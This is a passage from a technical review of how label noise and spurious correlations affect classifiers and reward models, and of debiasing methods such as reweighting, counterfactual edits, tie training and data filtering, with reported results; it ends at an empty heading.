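A model can also be marked wrong because the label is wrong. *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect by randomly flipping some of the training labels in Waterbirds, a set of bird photos in which waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land. The table shows each model's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

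| Training method | No added noise (%) | 10% noise (%) | 20% noise (%) | 30% noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Just Train Twice | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Uncertainty-based selection | 82.8 | 84.2 | 83.2 | 81.8 |

With 30% noise, Just Train Twice was right on only 10.7% of all test photos, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Simple arithmetic can explain this. Suppose that the first model recognizes a certain kind of photo correctly and that a share $e$ of those photos have the wrong label. The mislabeled photos all count as errors, so the second model sees them λ times and the others once. The wrong labels outweigh the right ones when

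$$\lambda e > 1-e$$

At 20% noise, this happens as soon as λ exceeds 4, and the second model then learns to give the wrong answer.

### How often do preference judges disagree?

Preference labels are noisy enough for this to matter. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators was close to 80% on 300 pairs. Individual judgments also change over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons.

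Suppose that one response is always better and that each judge independently picks the worse one with probability $e$. Two judges then agree with probability

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2$$

Agreement of 80% corresponds to a noise rate of about 11%, and agreement of 72.6% to about 16%. These rates could be too low, because judges who share a bias towards long responses agree even when they are wrong. They could also be too high, because some disagreements reflect different tastes rather than errors.

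Let $a$ be the probability that the first model picks the better response, and assume that its mistakes are independent of the judges' mistakes. It disagrees with the label when it is right and the label is wrong, or when it is wrong and the label is right. The share of mislabeled pairs among its apparent errors is therefore

$$\frac{ae}{ae + (1-a)(1-e)}$$

| Noise rate | First model right on 70% of pairs | Right on 80% | Right on 90% |
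|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 22% | 33% | 53% |
| 16% | 31% | 43% | 63% |
| 20% | 37% | 50% | 69% |

If 16% of the labels are wrong and the first model is right 80% of the time, 43% of the pairs counted as its errors are mislabeled. That share rises as the first model improves and reaches half when the model is as accurate as the labels.

Product of experts can also reverse a correct preference. Suppose judges choose the better response in 84% of pairs, but an overconfident bias model gives that response a probability of 0.9. Training pushes the sum of the two models' margins toward ln(0.84/0.16), or 1.66. The bias model already contributes ln 9, or 2.20, so the main model learns a margin of −0.54 and gives the worse response a probability of 0.63. Reweighting has the same problem when each label is weighted by one minus the probability the bias model gives it. Among 100 such pairs, the 84 correct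 labels have a total weight of 8.4 and the 16 wrong ones have a total weight of 14.4. Confidence regularization is safer because its targets keep the order of the teacher's predictions.

Conflicting labels may even cause shortcut learning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to make reward models learn cues such as text format. Upweighting pairs whose labels contradict a first model's predictions could add to this problem.

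### Can developers avoid upweighting mislabeled pairs?

Oh and colleagues select examples on which a model is uncertain, regardless of the label. They prove, for a simplified setting, that such examples are no more likely than average to be mislabeled, while examples with a high loss are more likely. The proof assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, but in preference data, labels for close calls are probably wrong more often. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants repeated their choice 73.9% of the time when they had first rated a response "much" better and 58.6% of the time when they had rated it "slightly" better. A reward model is likely to be uncertain about many of these close calls too.

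Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* that loss-based selection still fails under label noise. With 30% noise, the worst-group accuracy of a method that upweights high-loss examples fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds. The accuracy of their own method fell only from 90.9% to 85.3%. It gives more weight to training photos that resemble validation photos of the same class from the rare groups, such as waterbirds on land. But someone has to label the background of each validation photo, so they must already know that the background is a shortcut.

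Jo and colleagues also confined the noise to the rare groups. An earlier method, which corrects labels by comparing similar examples, fell from 88.1% to 7.5% as the noise in those groups rose from 10% to 60%. Preference data may contain this kind of noise, since judges who prefer longer responses make most of their mistakes when the shorter response is better.

Cleaner labels would help every debiasing method. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), annotators avoided contradicting one another 63% of the time, and better instructions raised this to 75%. Developers could also upweight only pairs where the preference is strong or several judges agree.

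### Choosing settings without a challenge set

All these methods have settings, such as how long to train the first model. Liu and colleagues chose theirs by worst-group accuracy on validation data with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%, below the 72.6% of an ordinary model tuned for worst-group accuracy. So someone still has to know the bias to tune the method, even though training doesn't require it. However, a validation set of only 119 labeled photos was enough to reach 86.9%.

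Clark and colleagues tuned on examples similar to those in their hard MNLI test set, but they used the same weight of 0.2 for every task and didn't tune on HANS. Utama and colleagues tuned on only training data, so their gains on HANS don't depend on having seen it. They required the bias model to reach 60–70% accuracy on training examples it hadn't seen and to give more than 90% of its answers a probability above 0.9.

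The accuracy rule doesn't carry over to reward models, as explained above, and the confidence rule is risky with noisy labels. Some reward-model researchers tune on part of a benchmark. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* used one part of RewardBench for validation and another for testing, so its RewardBench results don't show whether the settings work on a different collection of pairs. Its RM-Bench results test that better.

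A practical alternative is to build a small set of carefully checked pairs for each of several suspected biases, then choose the settings whose lowest score across those sets is highest. Developers would still need to name some biases, but only for evaluation. They could keep other biases out of the tuning set to test whether the gains extend to them.

### A reward-model method with guarantees

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, from October 2025, uses disagreement between judges to find biases that nobody has named. It assumes that each response has hidden features and that judge $k$ bases the reward on a subset of them, $Z_{A_k}$:

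$$R_k = W^{(k)} Z_{A_k} + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ contains the judge's weights and $\varepsilon_k$ is noise. If one judge uses features 1 to 4 and another uses features 3 to 5, they share features 3 and 4. The paper proves that the shared features can be recovered, up to a reversible transformation, if the features and the judges' weights vary enough.

The shared features are exactly the legitimate ones only if two more conditions hold. Every judge must use all the legitimate features, and no spurious feature may influence every judge. Length violates the second condition if every judge likes longer responses. Factual accuracy could violate the first, since a judge who can't check a claim may ignore whether it is true. The theorem also concerns numerical rewards from each judge, whereas preference datasets usually record choices.

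The paper didn't test this version on data. Its experiments use a second version, which requires a label for the suspected bias. A network compresses each text into two groups of variables, with a penalty that keeps one group independent of the bias label. The reward model takes only that group as input. The guarantee covers only features that are independent of the label, so if the label is length, the guarantee doesn't protect useful detail that makes responses longer.

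In one experiment, "Yes, you are right" appeared more often in preferred responses in the training data, and its correlation with the correct answer varied in the test data. In another, positive shoe reviews in the training data mentioned color and negative ones mentioned size. The table shows the lowest accuracy across test sets with different strengths of the correlation.

| Reward model | Agreement phrase (%) | Color and size (%) |
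|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47 | 31 |
| Penalty for dependence on the bias | 54 | 34 |
| New method | 63 | 60 |
| Random scores | 49 | 49 |

Much of the gain on shoe reviews may come from the compression itself. A reward model given both groups of variables, including the group meant to contain the bias, had a worst-case accuracy of 55%. Removing that group added only 5 points, though it also reduced a separate measure of reliance on color and size from 0.42 to 0.15. The reward models were small networks built on BERT, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

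*RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a trained model to propose explanations for a reward model's preferences. It treats explanations that seem unrelated to quality as candidate biases. It then rewrites rejected responses to add each suspected feature and trains the reward model to keep rejecting them. Nobody has to list the biases in advance, but the filtering step must still classify a feature such as length as either a bias or a sign of quality.

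## Does training on minimally edited examples help?

Most of the methods so far change how a model learns from its examples, but another approach is to change the examples. If someone edits a few words of a hypothesis so that its label changes, the two versions share most of their accidental features, so a model can't use those shared features to tell them apart.

### Edits for testing and edits for training

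*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) gives an example in which the premise describes a lady standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. This premise entails the hypothesis "The two children near the lady are eating something." Changing "eating" to "drinking" makes the hypothesis a contradiction, and so does changing "two" to "three."

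Contrast sets use such edits for testing. Gardner, Artzi and colleagues introduced them in 2020 and had NLP researchers write them by hand. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) reports that this took one to three minutes per example on most datasets. An expert can choose edits that test a particular skill, such as counting. A model that answers "entailment" for both the original and the edited version has missed the difference.

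Counterfactually augmented data adds minimally edited examples to the training set. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2020) asked crowdworkers to change the labels of SNLI examples by editing the premise or the hypothesis as little as possible. The hypothesis alone then gave fewer clues to the label. But crowdworkers writing edits can fall into habits, just as the original writers of SNLI did.

### No advantage over ordinary data

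Huang and colleagues trained RoBERTa-base on three datasets:

- 1,700 ordinary SNLI examples
- the same 1,700 examples plus their edited versions, 8,300 in total
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI examples, sampled five times

They tested the models on MNLI, whose premises come from other sources. Adding the edited examples to the 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but the resulting models did no better than models trained on 8,300 ordinary examples.

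An edited example repeats most of the original's wording, so it exposes the model to less new language. The ordinary dataset of 8,300 examples contains about 60,200 different four-word sequences, and the edited one contains about 42,500.

On most tests of specific skills, models trained on the edited and ordinary datasets of equal size performed similarly. The exception was a test that adds "and false is not true" to every MNLI hypothesis, which doesn't change the correct label. Models trained with the edited examples did worse on it than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the association between negation and contradiction.

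### Why a narrow range of edits can hurt

Joshi and He explain these results with an example. If the training data contain only the original pizza hypothesis and the version with "drinking," the verb is the only word that predicts the label. A model can then ignore every other word, including "two," but it will fail on "three children."

They make the argument precise with a linear model. Each example has a label $y$ of 1 or −1, legitimate features $x_r$ and spurious features $x_s$:

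$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

A complete edit reverses the label and moves all the legitimate features to match, but leaves the spurious ones alone:

$$(x_r,\ x_s,\ y) \;\rightarrow\; (x_r - 2y\mu_r,\ x_s,\ -y)$$

Every value of $x_s$ now occurs once with each label, so $x_s$ is uncorrelated with the label and linear regression gives it a weight of zero. This works without identifying the spurious features. But the model also learns to ignore any legitimate feature that the edit leaves unchanged, because its values also occur once with each label.

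Incomplete edits can therefore be worse than no edits. Suppose three legitimate features are equally informative and the spurious features are as informative as all three together. On test data where the spurious features are random, a model trained on ordinary data has a mean squared difference of 0.17 from the ideal model. If the edits change only one of the three legitimate features, the difference rises to 0.25.

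To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the crowdworkers' edits by type. They trained RoBERTa on 700 SNLI examples and 700 edits of a single type, then tested it on each type. The baseline model was trained on 1,400 ordinary examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Words replaced | Words inserted | Phrases replaced | Numbers changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
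|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Words replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrases replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14.3 points. Training on phrase replacements transferred best to other types of edit, probably because phrase replacement is a broad category that overlaps with them.

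With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose as the number of edit types increased. But edited data beat ordinary data only up to about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, more edited data added few new kinds of evidence, while ordinary data kept adding them. RoBERTa scored 70.0% on MNLI when trained on the full edited dataset, compared with 73.8% when trained on the same amount of ordinary data.

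The edits also made known artifacts worse. Compared with the original data, the edited data had a higher share of contradictions among hypotheses with a negation and a higher share of entailments among pairs with high word overlap. On MNLI pairs where a negation wrongly suggests a contradiction, models trained on edited data scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

### Unlearning a shortcut without learning the task

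Even well-chosen counterexamples may only teach a model to drop a shortcut. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, tested this with sequences of ten numbers. In one version of the task, the correct label is 1 if two adjacent numbers are identical. In the initial 200,000 training examples, a 2 appears in every sequence with such a duplicate and in no others, so a model can label them all correctly by looking for a 2.

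They then added two kinds of counterexamples, up to 100,000 of each: sequences with a 2 and no duplicate, and sequences with a duplicate and no 2. In total, they trained 1,191 small networks on four versions of the task, which differed in how hard the legitimate feature was to detect.

Adding sequences with a 2 and no duplicate taught the networks to label such sequences correctly. On average across the four versions, this had no significant effect on sequences that had only the legitimate feature. When that feature was hard to detect, many networks stopped relying on the 2 without learning to use duplicates instead. When counterexamples made up no more than about 1% of the training data, the networks often just learned a different rule about the number 2.

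Jha and colleagues point out that one kind of counterexample is easier to obtain than the other. Templates can produce any number of non-entailments with high word overlap, but someone has to write the entailments with low overlap. Similarly, for reward models, padding a bad response is easier than finding an excellent response that is very short. A developer who adds only padded bad responses may teach the model that padding is bad without teaching it what makes a response good.

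The networks were small and not pretrained, and real tasks have many shortcuts and many legitimate features. But the experiment is a good reason to evaluate augmentation on more than the pattern it targets.

### Filtered synthetic data

The best NLI results with added data come from a method that generates new examples instead of editing existing ones. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, trained GPT-2 to write premises, labels and hypotheses. They discarded examples when an NLI model had low confidence in the label, then built a new dataset in batches. After each batch, they computed the z-statistic of Gardner and colleagues for a set of simple features and rejected new examples that contained the features most strongly associated with their label.

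The features were single words, word pairs, hypothesis length, word overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only model. At first, this filter rejected about 85% of the examples generated from SNLI, because GPT-2 had learned the artifacts too. GPT-2 was therefore trained further to avoid the artifacts.

The table shows BERT-base's accuracy in percent. The last column is the average accuracy across seven groups of tests from Liu, Zheng and colleagues, who had found that corrections for a single bias rarely transferred.

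| Training data | MNLI | MNLI-hard | HANS | Average of seven test groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MNLI | 83.9 | 76.4 | 54.4 | 71.2 |
| Original plus filtered synthetic data | 84.7 | 79.0 | 62.6 | 74.3 |
| Filtered original plus filtered synthetic data | 82.6 | 78.9 | 67.7 | 75.4 |

The largest gain on HANS is 13.3 points, though the ordinary model scored below the 61–64% that other researchers reported for BERT. The final accuracy of 67.7% is about what product of experts achieves. Combining the two methods, by training with product of experts on the second dataset in the table, raised accuracy to 68.8% on HANS and 80.5% on MNLI-hard.

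These gains are broader than those from correcting one bias, partly because the filter covers many features. Some of the tests concern features outside the filter. For example, accuracy on one test of logical inference rose from 85.5% to 89.1%, while accuracy on the stress tests barely changed. But the new datasets have about 744,000 examples, nearly twice as many as MNLI, so some of the gains may come from their size. Comparing them with the same number of unfiltered synthetic examples would show how much the filter contributes.

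### Does the size of the comparison matter for reward models?

The comparison with equal amounts of ordinary data was a strong argument against edited NLI data because people wrote both. Joshi and He cite evidence that editing an example costs about as much as writing a new one, so a developer might as well buy new examples.

The costs are different for reward models because a language model can rewrite thousands of responses cheaply, while new human judgments remain expensive. Edited pairs can therefore be worth adding even if each one improves the model less than an ordinary pair. Finding out why a method works still requires comparing training sets of equal size, since a gain might come from more training rather than from the edits.

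### Pairing responses with other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu and colleagues create new preference pairs without editing any text. For each prompt, they take its own two responses and the responses to two other prompts drawn at random. The six responses form 15 pairs, which they label by three rules:

- If both responses belong to the prompt, the original label stands.
- If only one belongs to the prompt, that one wins, even if the judge had rejected it.
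- If neither belongs to the prompt, the pair is a tie, with a target probability of one half.

This gives one original pair, eight pairs with one response on topic and six ties. Suppose chosen responses average 200 words and rejected ones 150. In the eight pairs, half of the winners and half of the losers are originally chosen responses and the rest are originally rejected ones, so winners and losers both average 175 words. They also match on average in formatting, stock phrases and any other feature of the response alone, including features nobody has named.

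Many of the new pairs are too easy to be useful, so Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. The training set grew from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Reward model | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
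| Ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| With added pairs | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |

The reasoning score fell by 4.0 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that math and coding pairs depend less on artifacts to begin with. The added pairs may also teach the wrong skill for these questions, because they reward any on-topic answer, while a reasoning test usually requires choosing between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem.

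One experiment tested a shortcut by adding the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses before training. It then inserted the phrase at random into new responses and used best-of-n selection. The ordinary reward model selected responses with the phrase more often than the one trained with added pairs. The labeling rules don't mention this phrase, so the result is evidence that the method can handle a feature that wasn't specified in advance.

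The ties contributed little. Liu and colleagues used the reward models to train policies with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without reinforcement learning. In a length-corrected comparison with GPT-4, the policy trained using the ordinary reward model won 33.5% of the time. Adding the new pairs without ties to the reward model's training data raised this to 51.7%, and including ties raised it to 52.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from pairs in which an off-topic response loses.

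The experiment's main weakness is that the two reward models were trained on different amounts of data. Each made one pass through its data, so the model with added pairs had more than three times as much training. *A Long Way to Go* also found that off-topic pairs reduced reliance on length without lowering accuracy, which makes it less likely that extra training explains the whole result.

### Rewriting the rejected response

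Bharadwaj and colleagues use a fine-tuning method closer to the edited NLI data. It targets the five features whose effect on preferences they had measured: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They start with pairs in which neither response has the feature, and GPT-4o rewrites the rejected response to add it. The chosen response is unchanged and remains the preferred one. They then fine-tune existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

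On average, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. Average accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the original reward models had not chosen lists or flattery more often than people did. Their training pairs make overcorrection likely because the response with the added feature is always the rejected one. A model can learn from these pairs to penalize lists even for prompts where people want them. Jha and colleagues warn about one-sided counterexamples of this kind.

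The two responses in a new pair also differ in more ways than the feature. The rejected response was already worse before GPT-4o rewrote it, so a reward model can often rank the pair correctly without using the feature. Pairing the original rejected response with GPT-4o's rewrite of it would isolate the feature better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compare the fine-tuned reward models only with the originals, so part of the improvement may come from additional training, including on the Chatbot Arena pairs. They test the five features they edited and overall accuracy. Testing whether training against jargon also changes a preference for, say, emojis or confident language would show how far the effect extends to features they didn't edit.

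### Editing the qualities that matter

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reverses the approach by editing the legitimate features. In its method, Crome, a language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels an improved answer as better than the original, and the original as better than a worsened one. It also matches pairs of answers with an unrelated question and labels them as ties, much like the third rule in *RRM*.

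The table shows the RewardBench accuracy in percent of Bradley–Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B, all trained on UltraFeedback with or without added pairs.

| Training data | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3 | 58.9 | 69.3 | 91.2 | 79.1 |
| *RRM* pairs | 97.2 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 94.4 | 83.5 |
| Crome pairs | 96.3 | 65.8 | 84.1 | 95.7 | 85.5 |

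Here, the *RRM* pairs improved reasoning, so the loss that Liu and colleagues found doesn't occur with every dataset. Crome's advantage is mostly in safety.

Crome has the best evidence on features that nobody edited. The benchmark reWordBench changes prompts and responses in ways that should not affect how the responses are ranked, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant text or code. Crome's training data don't target these changes. In one experiment, Crome was more accurate than the two reward models it was compared with on 21 of 23 types of change.

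The ties mattered more here than in *RRM*. Reward models trained only on the improved and worsened answers did worse on both benchmarks than those also trained on ties. Models trained on an alternative kind of tie, made by rewriting the rejected answer to match the chosen one's content while keeping its own style, did best on reWordBench.

*RRM* is a useful comparison because it also adds artificial pairs, but it doesn't show what the same number of ordinary pairs would do. Crome's pairs may also transfer knowledge from the language model that writes them. When Gemma 3 27B wrote the pairs instead of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Crome's advantage over *RRM* on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points for reward models that compare two responses directly, so the weaker model's edits were still useful.

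Joshi and He's argument also applies here. If the language model leaves a quality off its list, no edit shows that it matters. The ties may even teach the reward model to ignore that quality, because two answers to the wrong question count as equal even if only one is coherent. The ordinary pairs in the training data reduce this risk, since they still contain every quality the judges cared about.

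### Ties between equally good responses

Tie training, which Moya, Semendinger and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses pairs of equally good responses that differ only in spurious features. The developer picks the winner of each pair by a coin flip. If $m$ is the model's reward margin between the two responses, the average loss and its gradient are

$$\ell(m) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(m) + \log\sigma(-m)\big], \qquad \ell'(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\left(\tfrac{m}{2}\right)$$

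The gradient is 0 for a margin of 0, about 0.05 for a margin of 0.2 and 0.38 for a margin of 2. A tie therefore provides no training signal when the model already scores both responses equally.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) use this to choose ties. They train a model on the ordinary comparisons, then keep the ties to which it gives the largest margins in either direction. They prove that, for a simplified model with normally distributed features, this is the best way to choose ties using only the margins.

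They tested the method by training Llama-3.2-1B with DPO on two tasks. In one, which of two hotels is better depends mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as the age of the building, usually favor the better hotel too. In the other, a safe response is always better than an unsafe one, and the safe response usually has more emojis. The test data reverse both correlations. With 500 ties selected by margin, accuracy on the hotel task was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. On the emoji task, the figures were 68.4% and 59.3%.

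Moya and colleagues also used test data in which the spurious features were random, to check that the model had not just learned the opposite shortcut. In a linear model with artificial data, 100 selected ties raised accuracy on this randomized test data from 71.0% to 80.2%, compared with 77.1% for random ties. Using all 500 available ties lowered accuracy on ordinary test data from 86.0% to 84.2%.

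These experiments hold the number of ties constant, which isolates the effect of choosing them well. They don't compare adding ties with adding the same number of ordinary comparisons, though the theory predicts that more comparisons with the same correlations wouldn't remove the shortcut. The tests reverse only the features that the ties vary, so they provide no evidence about other features.

Selection by margin could also go wrong on real responses. If a rewrite accidentally makes a response worse, a good reward model will give the two versions a large margin, so the method will select the pair and teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. The hotel and emoji tasks avoid this problem because the edits can't affect the true ranking. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct reliable ties for natural data.

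### What label should a padded response get?

Even a careful edit to a response's length can leave the correct preference label unclear. Labeling a padded copy as a tie with the original teaches the reward model that padding is harmless. Always labeling the copy as worse may teach the model to penalize length, including useful detail. People could compare the two versions and choose the right label for each prompt.

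The NLI results suggest using edits that change length for different reasons. A developer could add padding, add relevant detail, cut repetition and cut a necessary step, then label each pair by whether the edit improved the response. The longer response would be better in some pairs and worse in others, so length alone wouldn't predict the label, and the pairs would provide evidence about what the extra words contribute.

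## Should easy examples be removed from the training data?

Adding edited examples gives a model more cases in which a shortcut fails. Removing examples in which the shortcut works also makes it less reliable in the training data, and requires no new text. If developers don't know which shortcuts a dataset contains, they can remove the examples that are easy for a model. But an example can be easy because a shortcut solves it or because the answer is obvious, and models need to learn obvious answers too.

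### Filtering out predictable examples

AFLite, short for Lightweight Adversarial Filtering, removes examples whose labels simple classifiers can predict. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI as follows:

1. Train RoBERTa-large on a random 10% of the data and set that 10% aside. Use the trained model to turn every other example into a fixed vector.
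2. Split these examples at random into a training part and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the training part and have it label the held-out part. Repeat with many random splits.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, up to a fixed number, as long as their scores reach a threshold.
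5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining data until too few examples reach the threshold or the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Suppose an example is in the held-out part of 40 splits and the classifiers label it correctly 38 times. Its score is 0.95, so it could be removed under a threshold of 0.75. An example they label correctly 20 times out of 40 would stay.

The classifiers are simple, but their input vectors come from RoBERTa-large after it has trained on about 55,000 SNLI examples, so the vectors probably contain the results of some real inference. A high score therefore shows that an example is easy for RoBERTa, not that it contains an artifact.

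Filtering reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000. The table shows how RoBERTa-large did on other test sets after training on each version. The HANS columns cover only the pairs whose correct label is non-entailment.

| Training data | HANS, lexical overlap (%) | HANS, subsequence (%) | HANS, constituent (%) | World knowledge (%) | Competence stress test (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 77.9 |
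| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 | 53.9 | 79.1 |

Training on the filtered data gave clearly better results on HANS than training on the full dataset, but a model that had only become more likely to answer "non-entailment" would improve there too. On the other tests, the differences from the full dataset were small and went in both directions. The random subset did best on world knowledge.

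Discarding data can also hurt accuracy more than the filtering helps. Le Bras and colleagues filtered ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photos, down to 40% of its size. On a set of photos chosen to be difficult for image classifiers, the best model scored 10.4% after training on the filtered photos and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. After training on all the photos, it scored 20.6%.

### Filtered test sets depend on the filter

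AFLite can also make a test harder. With a lower threshold, it kept 92,000 training examples, and RoBERTa's accuracy on test examples filtered the same way was 62.6%, compared with 92.6% on ordinary SNLI. The smaller training set explains little of this drop, since a model trained on a random 92,000 examples scored 88.3%. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so the filtered test has a larger share of examples that are difficult for people or have doubtful labels.

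The score depends on which model did the filtering. RoBERTa scored 78.9% when the vectors came from an older network, 71.4% when they came from BERT and 62.6% when they came from RoBERTa itself. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports experiments with 18 pretrained models in which filtering lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter. The ranking of models also changed with the choice of filter, and filtering favored examples on which annotators disagreed. A benchmark made of the pairs that one reward model gets wrong would have the same problems, and the bias toward disputed examples would be worse because preference labels are noisier.

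### Dataset cartography

Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, measure difficulty by how a model's predictions change during training. After each of $E$ passes through the data, called epochs, they record the probability $p_e$ that the model gives to the correct label. An example's confidence is the mean of these probabilities, and its variability is their standard deviation:

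$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e, \qquad \hat\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\big(p_e-\hat\mu\big)^2}$$

Suppose the probabilities over five epochs are 0.2, 0.9, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.7. Their mean is 0.60. The differences from the mean are −0.4, 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. The squares of these differences average 0.068, and the square root of that is 0.26. The table compares this example with two others.

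| Type of example | Probability of the correct label in epochs 1 to 5 | Confidence | Variability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to learn | 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98, 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| Ambiguous | 0.20, 0.90, 0.40, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Hard to learn | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Most of SNLI is easy to learn by this measure. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on different thirds of several datasets, including QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. In each pair of columns, the first shows accuracy on ordinary test data and the second shows accuracy on a harder test from another source.

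| Training data | SNLI (%) | NLI Diagnostics (%) | MNLI (%) | NLI Diagnostics (%) | QNLI (%) | Adversarial SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.0 | 61.8 | 90.2 | 65.0 | 93.7 | 81.7 |
| Random third | 91.3 | 60.4 | 89.8 | 64.6 | 92.7 | 78.3 |
| Third with lowest confidence | 91.8 | 62.0 | 89.5 | 65.3 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Third with highest variability | 92.2 | 63.5 | 90.1 | 66.9 | 93.8 | 83.9 |

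Training on the most ambiguous third of the examples worked as well as training on the whole dataset when measured on ordinary test data, and scored about two points higher on the other tests. On WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions, it also did better than training on a third selected with AFLite. The method doesn't save computing time, because finding the ambiguous examples requires first training a model on the whole dataset.

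### Some easy examples are necessary, and many hard ones are wrong

Ambiguous examples alone are not enough to train a model. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than chance, although it could learn from a random 17%. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous examples with easy ones allowed the model to learn. It then did better than the model trained on random examples on in-distribution tests, but not on out-of-distribution ones.

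Hard examples often have the wrong label. Swayamdipta and colleagues flipped the labels of 1% of WinoGrande's examples, retrained the model and found that its confidence on those examples dropped. They then trained a classifier to recognize flipped labels from the model's confidence alone. It flagged about 15,000 of SNLI's roughly 500,000 examples. Two of the researchers relabeled 50 flagged and 50 unflagged examples without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged examples to be mislabeled or too ambiguous to label, compared with 4% of the unflagged ones.

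In a small replication, *Evaluating and Crafting Datasets Effective for Deep Learning With Data Maps*, Bishnu and Gondoputro (2022) found that training on only the hardest examples can work badly. They trained DistilRoBERTa, a smaller model, on different thirds of SNLI. Test accuracy was 88.9% with the most ambiguous third, 87.9% with a random third, 82.9% with the easiest and 58.6% with the hardest. RoBERTa-large had reached 91.8% with its hardest third, so the result seems to depend heavily on the model. Among the hard examples, they found a description of two dogs playing in the snow wrongly labeled as contradicting "Two dogs are outside."

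Wrong labels among the hard examples are a bigger problem for preference data than for NLI data. If 16% of the preference labels are wrong, as the agreement among InstructGPT's labelers suggests, and all of the wrong labels are in the hardest third of the examples, then 48% of that third is mislabeled.

### Easy and hard pairs in policy training

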